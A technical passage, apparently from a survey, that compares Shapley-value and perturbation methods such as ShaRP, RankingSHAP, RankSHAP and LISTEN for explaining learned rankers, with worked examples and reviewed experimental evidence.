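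Reading behaviour also can't show which explainer is more faithful. Readers behaved much the same whether they saw heuristic reasons, reasons for the score, or reasons for the position, although these differ greatly in how well they describe the ranker. Ter Hoeve argues that Blendle should provide faithful explanations anyway because users say they want explanations. The survey supports this only in part. It covered whether more information about why Blendle chose an article would be useful, but not how much readers would mind a plausible but wrong reason.

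## Changing several features together: Shapley values computed on rank

Changing one feature at a time, as LISTEN does, can miss features that matter only in combination. In the three-item example, lowering either x0 or x2 to its minimum leaves d0 in first place, but lowering both cuts its score to 0.6 and puts it behind d1, which scores 0.75. The two features are redundant because either one, at its original value, is enough to keep d0 first. Changing them one at a time therefore gives both an importance of zero.

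An explainer could change both features together, but it would then have to divide the lost place in the ranking between them, usually with the Shapley value.

### How the Shapley value divides the credit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earn together. Suppose the players join the group one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount they add to the group's earnings when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. In an explanation, the players are features, and each feature has its reference value until it joins, when it takes its actual value.

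For n features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φ(j) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S with j) − v(S)], summed over all sets S of the other features

Here v(S) is the outcome when only the features in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j.

To explain d0's position, we use the lowest permitted values, (0, 0, 0.6), as the reference and define v(S) as the number of places d0 gains compared with having all three features at the reference.

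| Features at their actual values | d0's score | d0's position | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 3rd | 0 |
| x0 | 0.5 | 3rd | 0 |
| x1 | 0.6 | 2nd | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 3rd | 0 |
| x0 and x1 | 0.8 | 1st | 2 |
| x0 and x2 | 0.7 | 2nd | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.8 | 1st | 2 |
| all three | 1.0 | 1st | 2 |

The three features can be added in six orders. In two of them, x0 lifts d0 by one place, and in the other four it makes no difference, so its Shapley value is 2/6, or 1/3. The same is true of x2. Feature x1 lifts d0 by one place in four orders and by two places in the other two, so its Shapley value is 8/6, or 4/3. The three values add up to 2, the number of places between third and first. One-at-a-time perturbation with the same reference values gives 0 for x0, 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

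The Shapley value can also explain d1's second place, which one-at-a-time perturbation could not. With all its features at the same reference values, d1 would be last, one place lower, so the features share credit for one place. When only x2 is at its minimum, d1 and d2 tie. If the tie-break ranks d1 above d2, each feature gets a third of the credit. If it ranks d2 above d1, x2 gets two thirds and the other two features get a sixth each.

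### What the Shapley value guarantees

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination:

- **Efficiency:** the features' values add up to the difference between the actual outcome and the reference outcome.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always have the same effect get the same value.
- **Uninformativeness:** a feature that never changes the outcome gets zero.
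- **Additivity:** if an outcome is the sum of two others, a feature's value for it is the sum of its values for those two.

Shapley values are additive, so a feature's contribution to an item's position is the sum of its contributions to the item being in the top 1, the top 2, and so on. In a list of three, an item gains one place from last by reaching the top two and another by reaching first. For d0, the features' Shapley values are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 for each of these steps, so their contributions to its position are 1/3, 4/3 and 1/3.

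None of these properties protects against an odd choice of features. Suppose the ranker stores x1 as two identical features with a weight of 0.15 each, instead of one with a weight of 0.3. Every item keeps its score. But lowering any one of the four features now reduces d0's score by at most 0.2, which is too little to change its rank, so one-at-a-time perturbation assigns no importance to any of them. Shapley values still give each feature some credit, but they change too. All four features get 1/2, so the two copies of x1 have a combined value of 1 instead of 4/3, and x0 and x2 each rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

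The calculation changes because it includes impossible cases in which one copy of x1 is high and the other is low. Treating the copies as a single player avoids these cases. Few rankers store a feature twice, but many have near-duplicates, such as whether a reader follows a topic and how many articles on it they have bought.

### ShaRP, step by step

Pliatsika and colleagues designed ShaRP to explain one item's place in a ranking of tabular data. They took their general approach from Quantitative Input Influence, a framework that applies Shapley values to classification. In that framework, the quantity of interest is the outcome to be explained. ShaRP has three quantities of interest for single items: the score, the rank, and whether the item is in the top-k.

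To find how much feature j contributes to an item's rank, ShaRP repeats these steps for every set S of the other features:

1. Draw a number of other items from the data to supply the replacement values.
2. For each one, make two altered copies of the item being explained. The first copy takes the drawn item's values for the features in S. The second takes its values for S and for j as well.
3. Remove the original item from the list, insert the first copy among the unchanged rivals, and record its position. Do the same with the second copy.
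4. Subtract the first position from the second, and average the differences over all the draws.

A positive average means the item's own value of j was helping, because the item falls on average when it loses that value. ShaRP then combines the averages for the different sets using the Shapley weights. For the top-k, it counts +1 if only the first copy is in the top-k and −1 if only the second is. The result is the exact Shapley value if ShaRP uses every set of features and takes replacement values from every other item.

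In an example from Pliatsika and colleagues, Texas A&M ranks 34th of the 189 departments in CSRankings. Its publications in systems research lift it by 20.78 places, those in AI by 19.52, interdisciplinary work by 18.71 and theory by 1.95. Together, these lift it 60.96 places above the middle of the list, which the researchers take to be 94.5, giving a predicted position of 33.54. The average of the positions from 1 to 189 is 95, which gives 34.04, closer to the actual rank of 34.

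Contributions measured in rank positions are easy to interpret in an audit. Pliatsika and colleagues trained two kinds of ranker on data about applicants to a moving company, with sex, race and weight-lifting ability as the features, and explained the ranks of 100 of the 2,000 test applicants. One ranker made almost no use of sex, but race raised applicants by roughly 400 positions across much of the list. The other relied heavily on both sex and race, often more than on weight-lifting ability. Training this second ranker on data adjusted for fairness gave weight-lifting ability more influence, but sex and race still dominated.

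### Why one item ranks above another

ShaRP's pairwise method takes all the replacement values from one rival, which makes the calculation much shorter and avoids sampling. For example, it can compare Georgia Tech, ranked fifth in CSRankings, with Stanford, ranked sixth. Georgia Tech ranks higher even though it has the higher adjusted publication count in only one of the four areas, systems (7.8 to 5.4). Stanford leads in AI (36.7 to 28.5), theory (13.3 to 6.9) and interdisciplinary work (11.5 to 10.2).

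ShaRP builds hybrids of Stanford and Georgia Tech, such as one with Stanford's figures for AI and systems and Georgia Tech's for theory and interdisciplinary work, and ranks each hybrid among the other departments. By this method, systems research lifts Georgia Tech five places compared with Stanford, but the other areas cancel most or all of that gain. The University of Michigan, in seventh place, also beats Stanford only in systems, but its lead there does not outweigh the other areas.

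Pliatsika and colleagues say that the contributions in a pairwise explanation add up to half the difference in rank. Their derivation compares the item with the average of the two items' outcomes. But the published algorithm starts from a copy of the rival alone, so its contributions should add up to the whole difference or to one place less. For adjacent departments like Georgia Tech and Stanford, all these totals are between zero and one. For departments ranked 5th and 50th, the derivation gives a total of 22.5, while the algorithm would give 44 or 45.

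The uncertainty of one place comes from a tie. When every feature has the rival's value, the altered item is an exact copy of a rival still in the list, and the pseudocode doesn't specify which goes first. This matters most for neighbours. If d0's replacement values come from d1, d0 can lose its lead only when both x0 and x1 are replaced, which produces such a tie. If the altered item is then ranked below d1, x0 and x1 each get half a place. If it is ranked above d1, no feature gets any credit for d0's lead. Counting a tie as half a place avoids this.

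### How long it takes and how accurate it is

The number of sets doubles with each extra feature. Pliatsika and colleagues timed the calculation on census data about people in Alaska, ranked by a model's prediction that they earn over $50,000 a year. Ten features give 1,024 sets, and with about 3,350 people, each person has about 3.4 million possible altered copies. An exact explanation of one person's rank took 1,957 seconds (about 33 minutes) on a 14-core server, while the pairwise method took 2.5 seconds.

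Drawing replacement values from only 20 people reduced the time to 9.45 seconds. At that rate, explaining everyone in the list would take about 9 hours instead of 76 days. But some of the speedup came from reusing model outputs that ShaRP had stored while explaining other people. With 100 draws, ShaRP took 151 seconds without stored outputs and 42 seconds with them.

When the scoring model is a quick formula, finding positions takes most of the time. For a ranking of 1,397 universities with five features, an exact explanation took 0.42 seconds for rank and 0.01 seconds for score.

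The approximation with 20 draws had a fidelity of 0.994. Pliatsika and colleagues compute fidelity by adding up an item's contributions, using the total to predict its position, and dividing the error by the length of the list:

fidelity = 1 − |actual position − predicted position| / number of items

In a list of 3,348 people, a fidelity of 0.994 means an average error of about 20 places. For Texas, with 135,924 people, the same number of draws gave a fidelity of 0.989, or an average error of about 1,500 places. Even an explanation that gave every feature zero, and so predicted the middle position for everyone, would have an average fidelity of 0.75.

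Exact Shapley values have perfect fidelity because the efficiency property guarantees that they add up to the right total. For d0, crediting each feature with 2/3 of a place, or crediting x2 with both places, would have the same fidelity as the correct values of 1/3, 4/3 and 1/3. Fidelity can therefore reveal sampling errors in the total, but it can't show whether the right features got the credit or whether the reference values were sensible.

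Another of ShaRP's shortcuts shows how little fidelity depends on the division. ShaRP considers only sets of features up to a certain size. With ten features, the other features form sets of 0 to 9 members, and each size carries a tenth of the Shapley weight, so stopping at size 2 includes three tenths of it. Because the published pseudocode doesn't rescale the result, the contributions should come out at roughly three tenths of their full size. If that were the only error, fidelity would be 1 minus a quarter of the missing share, which is close to what Pliatsika and colleagues measured.

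| Largest set | Weight included | Fidelity if contributions only shrink | Measured fidelity | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.850 | 0.856 | 3.39 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.900 | 0.904 | 7.37 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.950 | 0.951 | 9.28 |
| 9 (all sets) | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 9.45 |

Multiplying the contributions in the first row by 10/3 would probably bring fidelity close to 1, but it wouldn't test more sets or divide the credit better. A more useful check would compare the approximate and exact contributions for each feature.

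### Methods that change every item at once

ShaRP changes one item's features and leaves the other items unchanged. RankingSHAP and RankSHAP change the same features in every item, and the result explains the order of the list.

Heuss and colleagues built RankingSHAP around SHAP, a widely used set of methods for estimating Shapley values. SHAP selects features to hide and a background item to supply the replacement values. RankingSHAP substitutes those values in every document in the list, ranks the documents again, and computes Kendall's τ between the new order and the original. SHAP uses this coefficient in place of an ordinary model's prediction, so existing SHAP software works unchanged.

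With a weighted sum, replacing a feature with the same value in every item removes its influence on the order. Averaging over the possible orders of tied items, the three-item example gives these values for Kendall's τ:

- x0 gets 1/18, because ranking by x0 alone puts d1 last and reproduces the original order no better than chance.
- x1 gets 5/9, because it reproduces the original order alone.
- x2 gets 7/18, because it puts both d0 and d1 above d2 but can't separate them.

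So x2 matters much more to the order of the whole list than to d0's position, where it was worth no more than x0. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the feature that helps most, would choose x1, after which the other two would add nothing. The Shapley value gives x2 credit because x2 could provide most of x1's benefit on its own.

RankingSHAP can also measure how far a single document moves, but it still differs from ShaRP because it changes the other documents too. With every document changed, the contributions to d0's position are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to only one place. This is because hiding all three features makes the documents identical, so d0's average position is second. If only d0's features are hidden, as in ShaRP, it falls to third. ShaRP's version is better for explaining why an article is where it is, since the other articles actually have the features that put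 them in the list.

Hiding every feature also makes the result depend on how the software breaks ties. Standke and colleagues break ties by row number, so a table with no columns left keeps its stored order. If that is also the ranked order, hiding every feature appears to change nothing. In the three-item example, the Shapley values for Kendall's τ would then be −2/9, 1/9 and 1/9, which add up to zero.

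RankSHAP, by Chowdhury and colleagues, also changes every document, but it measures the list's quality, using NDCG, instead of its similarity to the original order. They developed it mainly for search engines in which the features are words and the rankers are language models.

*Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2023) extends LIME from explaining single predictions to explaining ranked lists. The method makes many altered versions of a query and its documents by changing how often words occur, and gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. It then trains a linear model to rank the documents in each version as the original ranker did, and uses the linear model's weights as the explanation.

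Training requires an error measure that changes smoothly with the weights. Kendall's τ and NDCG change only in jumps, when two items swap places, so the researchers tried four smooth substitutes. They also sampled word changes in a way that preserved the correlations between words in 1,000 training documents, which makes unrealistic combinations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The Rank-LIME results offer some direct evidence for changing features together. On a ranker based on the language model BERT, changing groups of words gave a more accurate linear model than changing one word at a time, with every measure of error tested. With the best measure, the average Kendall's τ between the linear model's ranking and BERT's rose from 0.43 to 0.49, and the time rose from 340 to 500 seconds. In the final comparison, which used 50 queries, the top ten documents for each, and explanations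 of eight words, Rank-LIME reached 0.47 for BERT and 0.61 for the word-matching formula BM25, and beat the other methods on both. But a τ of 0.47 means that it ordered about 73% of document pairs as BERT did, when guessing would get 50%, so much of BERT's ranking remained unexplained.

Rank-LIME's weights aren't guaranteed to add up to a particular total, and they aren't measured in rank positions. Heuss and colleagues also found that Rank-LIME could not easily handle categories such as the university a job applicant attended. In their own version, they altered each document separately, which gave every feature a different weight for each document, and then took the average or the highest of these weights.

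### The dispute over axioms

The Shapley value's four properties are often called axioms. Chowdhury and colleagues used NDCG to rewrite them for rankings as rank-efficiency, rank-missingness, rank-symmetry and rank-monotonicity. They argue that any standard attribution method for rankings should satisfy these axioms and that RankingSHAP violates them. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* accepts that RankSHAP satisfies them more consistently. Heuss and colleagues, however, say that RankingSHAP inherits SHAP's axioms directly, because ranking the documents and then computing Kendall's τ is still a function that outputs a single number.

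Both claims can be true because they concern different axioms. The original axioms hold for Shapley values computed from any value function (the rule that assigns a number to each set of features). Rank-efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the gain in NDCG. RankingSHAP's attributions add up to the gain in Kendall's τ, so they will usually fail this requirement even if every calculation is correct. RankSHAP would fail an axiom written for Kendall's τ in the same way.

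Changing only the value function is one way to test whether it explains the whole disagreement. The table shows Shapley values for the three-item list, computed by always changing all the items together and averaging over ties.

| Value function | x0 | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ with the original order | 0.056 | 0.556 | 0.389 | 1 |
| NDCG, with the ranker's scores as relevance | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0.065 |
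| NDCG, with only d1 relevant | −0.101 | −0.035 | 0.057 | −0.079 |

If the ranker's own scores serve as the relevance labels, NDCG and Kendall's τ give similar results. The three features' shares of the total are 8%, 56% and 36% with NDCG, and 6%, 56% and 39% with τ. But if a person judges only d1 relevant, x1 goes from the most important feature to a slightly harmful one, because the order it determines is poor. Each of the three rows satisfies the original axioms for its own value function.

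Most of the disagreement is therefore about what to explain. The axioms can't resolve it, because they specify how to divide a total but not which total to divide. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise warns that the choice of value function strongly affects Shapley attributions. NDCG suits a developer who wants to know what makes the results useful, while Kendall's τ suits one who wants to know why the ranker produced this order, whether or not the order is good.

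An explanation of the change in one item's position can satisfy RankSHAP's axioms. *CQD-SHAP* (2025) explains how the parts of a complex query affect an answer's rank. It applies RankSHAP's general formula, using the change in rank as the relevance label and giving every position the same weight. This is a little circular, because relevance normally comes from outside the ranking, but the axioms don't exclude it.

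The two methods' reported accuracy doesn't settle the dispute either. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* reports that RankSHAP consistently has higher fidelity than RankingSHAP. The test multiplies each top feature's attribution by its value, adds up the products, and checks whether the totals reproduce the original ranking. This treats Shapley values as weights, but for a weighted sum, a feature's Shapley value for an item's score already includes the feature's value, measured from the reference, so multiplying by the value again counts it twice. The test shows which attributions make better weights for a simple ranker, which is useful but isn't what either method was designed to measure.

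### When exact answers are out of reach

The computation took half an hour for ten features, and many rankers have far more. The two search datasets that Heuss and colleagues used have 46 and 136 features, and even 46 features form about 70 trillion sets. They could not compute exact values, so they tested RankingSHAP against estimates from 65,536 random samples, which they found stable enough.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in every case. Standke and colleagues identified which cases are easier when the values measure the importance of each weight in a ranking's scoring formula. They also showed that the same results hold for the importance of whole columns, which is close to what RankingSHAP measures.

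If the number of columns is fixed, the time to compute exact Shapley values grows only moderately with the length of the list. If the number of columns can grow, the difficulty depends on the effect function. When the ranker adds up weighted columns and all the numbers are small integers, Kendall's τ and one item's position can be handled exactly and efficiently. Top-k membership and maximum displacement are #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle. If the numbers can be arbitrarily large, position and Kendall's τ are #P-hard too.

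Position is easier to work with than top-k membership because an item's average position can be calculated one pair at a time, using only how often each competing item ranks above it. Top-k membership depends on how many competing items rank above it at the same time, and changing a weight affects all of them together.

That obstacle disappears when only one item changes, as in ShaRP. The other items' scores stay fixed, so the item is in the top-k whenever it scores higher than the kth-highest of them. Checking this takes one comparison, however long the list is. But the number of feature sets still doubles with each added feature.

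Sampling works in all the cases that Standke and colleagues studied. An explainer can add the features in a random order, record the effect of each one as it joins, repeat this many times, and average each feature's effects. For top-k membership, by a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality), about 3,000 random orders are enough to estimate one feature's contribution to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many features the ranker has.

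The guarantee covers the absolute error, not the error as a percentage of the contribution. Standke and colleagues show that for top-k membership, no efficient method can guarantee a small percentage error in most of the cases they study, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Sampling 3,000 orders is enough to show that a feature worth 0.3 matters more than one worth 0.1, but not to show reliably whether a feature worth 0.01 helps or hurts the item.

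## Rank-based and score-based attribution compared

Rank-based attribution measures the contribution of features by how much replacing them changes an item's position, while score-based attribution uses the change in the item's score. Software for score-based attribution is common and usually fast, so computing positions as well is worthwhile only if it produces different attributions.

### When the two can disagree

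Suppose the ranker is a pointwise scorer and an explainer changes the features of only one item. The rivals' scores stay fixed, so when a substitution lowers the item's score, the item falls past every rival in the gap:

places lost = number of rivals that score between the item's new score and its old score

When an item's score falls, a larger fall puts it below at least as many other items as a smaller one. So if replacing feature A lowers the score more than replacing feature B, it also moves the item down at least as many places. With one reference value per feature, the two methods therefore can't put these features in opposite orders. They can differ only when two features have different effects on the score but the same effect on position. For example, setting x0 to zero lowers d1's score by 0.10 and setting x1 to zero lowers it by 0.15, but neither change moves d1 down a place.

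The argument also holds for two features whose replacement raises the score. It fails if an explainer compares a rise with a fall by size alone. An item in first place can't move up, so a substitution that adds 0.3 to its score doesn't change its position, while one that subtracts 0.1 might move it down several places.

Changing several features together doesn't by itself cause rank-based attribution to reverse the score-based order of two features, A and B. The difference between their Shapley values is an average, over all sets of other features, of the difference in outcome between adding A and adding B. If the score is a weighted sum and A contributes more to it than B, adding A always gives the higher score, and so never a worse position. A's Shapley value for position is then at least as large as B's.

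A reversal can happen only if the method averages over several reference values, features interact, scores depend on other items, or a later step reorders the list.

An interaction between features can make score-based and rank-based attribution disagree about which of two features matters more. Suppose an item scores 0.34 with only feature A at its actual value and 0.30 with only B, and ten rivals score between these two values. When a third feature, C, is also at its actual value, the item scores 0.60 with A and 0.70 with B, and only one rival scores in between. B's Shapley value for the score is then 0.03 larger than A's, but A's Shapley value for position is 4.5 places larger than B's.

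If the ranker scores items in relation to one another, an item could move up even though its score fell by 0.1, because the scores of its closest rivals fell by 0.2. A step after scoring can also change an item's position. For example, X lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, so an explanation of its model's predictions would leave out one reason for a post's position.

### How averaging reverses the order

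Averaging over reference values is the most common reason the two methods disagree, because it affects even a simple weighted sum. Suppose an item scores 1.00, ten other items score between 0.96 and 1.00, and two more score between 0.50 and 0.96. Every reference value for feature A lowers the item's score by 0.04. Nine out of ten reference values for feature B leave the score unchanged, and the tenth lowers it by 0.50. On average, changing A lowers the score by 0.04 and moves the item down 10 places, while changing B lowers the score by 0.05 and moves the item down 1.2 places. Score-based attribution therefore rates B as more important, while rank-based attribution favors A.

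| Feature | Average loss of score | Average places lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 10 |
| B | 0.05 | 1.2 |

B matters more to the score, but A has a far greater effect on the item's position. Changing B only occasionally lowers the score, and when it does, the loss is more than twelve times as large as A's, but the item falls only two places further.

The opposite can happen when the nearest rivals are further away. If changing A always lowered the item's score by 0.06 and the closest rival scored 0.10 below the item, A would have the larger average effect on the score but no effect on position. If fifty rivals scored between 0.10 and 0.50 below the item, changing B would lower it by an average of five places.

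These reversals occur because we compared the features by their mean losses. B comes first for both score and position if we use the largest losses instead, and A comes first for both if we use the medians. LISTEN and ShaRP both take means, so they can order features differently from a score-based version of the same method.

Score-based attribution also depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring positive scores leaves the order of the items unchanged, but in the example above it changes A's average score loss to 0.078 and B's to 0.075, so A now has the larger effect on score as well as on rank. The average numbers of places lost stay at 10 and 1.2. This is a good reason to use rank-based attribution when the scale is arbitrary, as it often is for a model trained only to order items.

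### LISTEN's case against score attribution

Ter Hoeve and colleagues motivate LISTEN with the three-item example, which they use to argue that explaining an item's score can misidentify the features that determine its position. They measure a feature's contribution to the score as its weight times its value. This makes x2 the most important feature of d0, although only changes to x1 can alter d0's position.

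A feature's weight times its value is the score the item would lose if the feature fell to zero. The lowest permitted value of x2 is 0.6, so zero is an impossible reference value for x2. When ter Hoeve and colleagues measure changes in position, they use the permitted minimum and maximum instead. Their comparison therefore changes the reference values as well as the outcome. The table separates these two changes.

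| Item | Values substituted | Change in score for x0, x1, x2 | Change in position for x0, x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d0 | Zero | −0.20, −0.30, −0.50 | none, down 1, down 2 |
| d0 | Lowest permitted | −0.20, −0.30, −0.20 | none, down 1, none |
| d2 | Zero | −0.20, none, −0.35 | none, none, none |
| d2 | Permitted value that changes the score most | −0.20, +0.30, +0.15 | none, up 1, none |

The disagreement in ter Hoeve and colleagues' example comes entirely from the reference values. With permitted values as the reference, x1 has the largest effect on the score for both items, which is the answer they wanted. Even a rank-based method would pick x2 for d0 if the reference were zero.

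In Tan and colleagues' phone example, Phone A has the worst screen, yet the screen contributes most to its score. This example also counts only against methods that compute a feature's contribution as its weight times its value. If a score-based method instead replaced Phone A's screen with a rival's, the score would rise, so the method would give Phone A's screen a negative contribution.

Part of ter Hoeve and colleagues' argument still holds. Changing x0 or x2 alone to a permitted value cannot make d0 lose its lead, and d0's position shows this directly. The effects on d0's score could suggest otherwise, because x0 and x2 each affect it two thirds as much as x1 does. A score-based explanation can also show that neither change is enough if it states the size of the lead.

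### Evidence from computer science departments

Pliatsika and colleagues explained both the score and the rank of Texas A&M, which is 34th in CSRankings, and the two explanations order the features differently. Interdisciplinary research contributes most to the score, followed by AI, systems and theory. For the rank, the order is systems, AI, interdisciplinary research and theory, so three of the six pairs of features are reversed.

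Theory counts against the department's score but slightly in favour of its rank, probably because a few very productive departments pull up the average score but have much less effect on the average rank. Over 70% of departments score below the mean, so a department can be better than most in an area and still be below average.

Pliatsika and colleagues conclude that Texas A&M should focus on interdisciplinary research and AI to improve its score, but on systems research to improve its rank. This advice doesn't follow, because if the other departments stay the same, the change that raises the score most also raises the rank at least as much as any other change. The attributions show how much the department's current publications help it compared with other departments' publications. To find the effect of publishing more, one would instead have to add publications in each area and recompute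 the score.

They also divided the 189 departments into tenths by rank and explained the departments in each group. In the top 20%, score and rank gave the same relative importance to the four areas. Further down, many departments have nearly equal scores, so the score contributions become small and hard to tell apart. The rank contributions remain large because a small change in score can move a department past many others.

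Which kind of explanation is more informative depends on the question. The rank explanations show which area separates a department from its neighbours, but they can also make a tiny difference look important. The small score contributions correctly show that these departments are very similar.

#### The sensitivity test

Pliatsika and colleagues also tested whether similar departments get similar explanations. For each department and its neighbours, they plotted the difference in rank against the distance between explanations, with colour showing how similar the features were. They expected departments with similar features and ranks to have similar explanations, and departments with distant ranks to have different ones. Only ShaRP's rank explanations and another rank-based method, HIL, showed this pattern. SHAP, applied to the score, gave nearly identical explanations to departments with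 similar features even when their ranks were far apart.

The test favours rank-based methods by design. ShaRP's contributions add up to a department's distance from the middle of the list. If two departments are 40 places apart, their totals must differ by 40, so with four features their explanations must be at least 20 apart. Score contributions aren't tied to rank in this way. Pliatsika and colleagues report that ShaRP's score explanations also fit the expected pattern when the task is to explain scores, so the test mainly shows that an explanation should match the outcome being explained.

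SHAP's behaviour also isn't clearly a fault. If two departments have almost the same publications but are 30 places apart because the departments ranked between them have such close scores, similar explanations may be more useful.

A method called DEXER is designed to explain rank with less computation. It fits a linear model that predicts rank from the features, then explains that model with SHAP. In this test, it behaved much like the score-based methods. A linear model can't reproduce how position stays constant over some changes in score and jumps at others.

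#### The user study

In the only direct comparison with users, Pliatsika and colleagues recruited 13 people at their university: six PhD students, three postdocs, two professors and two research staff. Seven saw rank-based explanations of CSRankings and six saw score-based ones. Everyone answered 22 questions about why a department had its rank, why one department ranked above another, and which areas mattered in different parts of the list.

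The rank group got 73% of the answers right and the score group 67%, a difference of little more than one question per person. Average confidence was 4.15 out of 5 in the rank group and 3.90 in the score group. Treating all 286 answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to +17 percentage points for the difference in accuracy. Answers from the same person are related, so the true uncertainty is larger.

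The comments are more informative than the percentages. People in the score group found the explanations clear at the top of the list, where the differences were large. Lower down, one participant wondered whether a difference between 1.05 and 1.08 meant anything. The score group also expressed more distrust of the ranking, which could be a failure of the explanation or a reasonable response to learning how little separates the departments. Pliatsika and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

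### Evidence from hiring and search

Heuss and colleagues compared RankingSHAP with an ordinary SHAP explanation of the scores, which they call PointwiseSHAP, and with a greedy method that selects up to two features. They tested all three on their biased ranker for job candidates, whose rules are simple enough to show which features should matter. The ranker adds up skills, experience and a grade converted to a common scale. It multiplies the total by 0.7 for graduates of one university and by 0.1 for candidates who don't meet the job requirements. Graduates of another, favoured university are exempt from the requirements.

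They tested five lists of three or four candidates each. The table shows whether each method matched their expectations.

| List | Expected result | RankingSHAP | PointwiseSHAP | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary candidates, one unqualified | Requirements matter most | Yes | Yes | No |
| Includes an unqualified graduate of the favoured university | University matters more, requirements less | Yes | Yes | Yes |
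| Everyone is qualified | Requirements don't matter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Universities use different grading scales | University matters more than usual | Yes | No | No |
| Includes a strong graduate of the penalised university | University matters more than usual | Yes | No | No |

RankingSHAP matched all five expectations, and the other methods matched two each. PointwiseSHAP's error is clearest in the list of qualified candidates. Meeting the requirements greatly raises each candidate's score, but it can't explain their order because all the candidates meet the requirements.

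However, switching from score to position would not fix this. The top candidate scores 2.37. Changing only this candidate's requirements value to "not met" lowers the score to 0.24 and moves the candidate from first place to last. An explainer that changes one item at a time, like LISTEN or ShaRP, could therefore still attribute a large effect to the requirements. RankingSHAP avoids the problem because it gives every candidate the same replacement value. A score-based method could avoid it by taking replacement values from the other candidates on the list, since they all meet the requirements.

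The penalised graduate ranks third but would have ranked first without the penalty. PointwiseSHAP may not have shown this because it averages score contributions over several candidates, so a penalty that affects only one can disappear in the average. An explanation of this candidate's score alone could still have shown it.

#### The search datasets

Heuss and colleagues also trained a ranker on each of their two search datasets, MQ2008 (46 features) and MSLR-10k (136 features). They treated their sampled estimates as the correct attributions and measured by how many places, on average, each method misplaced the most important features. The table gives results from the 2024 version of the paper.

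| Method | Outcome it explains | MQ2008, top 3 features | MQ2008, top 10 | MSLR-10k, top 3 | MSLR-10k, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankingSHAP | Order of the list | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Rank-LIME, averaged | Order of the list | 1.2 | 6.2 | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| PointwiseSHAP | Score | 2.7 | 5.8 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| LIME | Score | 10.9 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| Random | None | 21.1 | 18.6 | 66.9 | 62.9 |

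RankingSHAP's near-perfect results are unsurprising because Heuss and colleagues defined the correct attribution as the quantity that RankingSHAP estimates. The test shows that RankingSHAP's default sampling gets close to an estimate made with many more samples, but not that this quantity is the best definition of importance.

The other rows are more useful for comparing score and order. On MQ2008, PointwiseSHAP comes close to the rank-based answer for the top three features, but on MSLR-10k it misplaces them by 24 places on average. So the two kinds of attribution can differ a lot on real data. However, the methods compared here also differ in whether they change one document or all of them, and Heuss and colleagues averaged the score-based attributions over the top five documents.

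They take Rank-LIME's second place as evidence that an explainer should consider the whole list, but the results are mixed. Rank-LIME is second for the top three features on both datasets, though by only 0.2 places on MSLR-10k. For the top ten, PointwiseSHAP beats it on MQ2008, and LIME applied to the score beats it on MSLR-10k.

A second measure compared the sizes of the attributions with the correct sizes. It is unfair to the score-based methods, because their attributions are in units of score, while the correct ones are in units of Kendall's τ. The 2025 version by Heuss and colleagues tests how correct and how complete an explanation is.

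### Whether score-based features affect the list

Score-based attribution may still find features that affect the ranking, even if it answers a different question. Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* for groceries that customers might buy again. They trained two rankers, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a neural network, on 28 features, such as how often a customer buys an item and how long ago they last bought it.

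For each customer and item, they chose three features, replaced them with their medians from the training data, and scored the item again. They then measured how much worse the new ranking predicted the customer's next basket. They chose the features in several ways:

- TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for the scores of decision trees, applied to XGBoost.
- Integrated gradients, which adds up how quickly the score changes along a path from a reference input to the actual one, applied to the neural network.
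- Language models that saw the feature values and cited three of them as reasons, without seeing the ranker's score.
- Random selection.

The table shows the drop in NDCG for the top five items. A larger drop means that the features mattered more. Dunnhumby and Instacart are public datasets, and the third dataset comes from a large grocery platform.

| Ranker | Dataset | TreeSHAP | Integrated gradients | GPT-4o, basic prompt | Random |
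|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Instacart | 0.039 | 0.036 | 0.046 | −0.007 |
| XGBoost | Dunnhumby | 0.084 | 0.112 | −0.032 | 0.007 |
| XGBoost | Grocery platform | 0.126 | 0.147 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| Neural network | Instacart | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.025 | −0.006 |
| Neural network | Dunnhumby | 0.156 | 0.152 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Neural network | Grocery platform | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

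In every case, both score-based methods found features that mattered much more than random ones. The features GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cited as reasons were much less reliable, although its explanations read well and nearly always quoted the numbers correctly.

The test can't show how faithful a method is to a particular ranker. In four of the six rows, the features that worked best came from the attribution for the other ranker. For example, integrated gradients was applied to the neural network, but the features selected with it affected XGBoost's rankings of Dunnhumby items more than those selected with TreeSHAP. Some of these gaps are small, and Cao and colleagues used only 100 customers per dataset. They warn that a median may be an unnatural value for a yes-or-no feature, and that correlated features left unchanged can hide the effect of the ones replaced.

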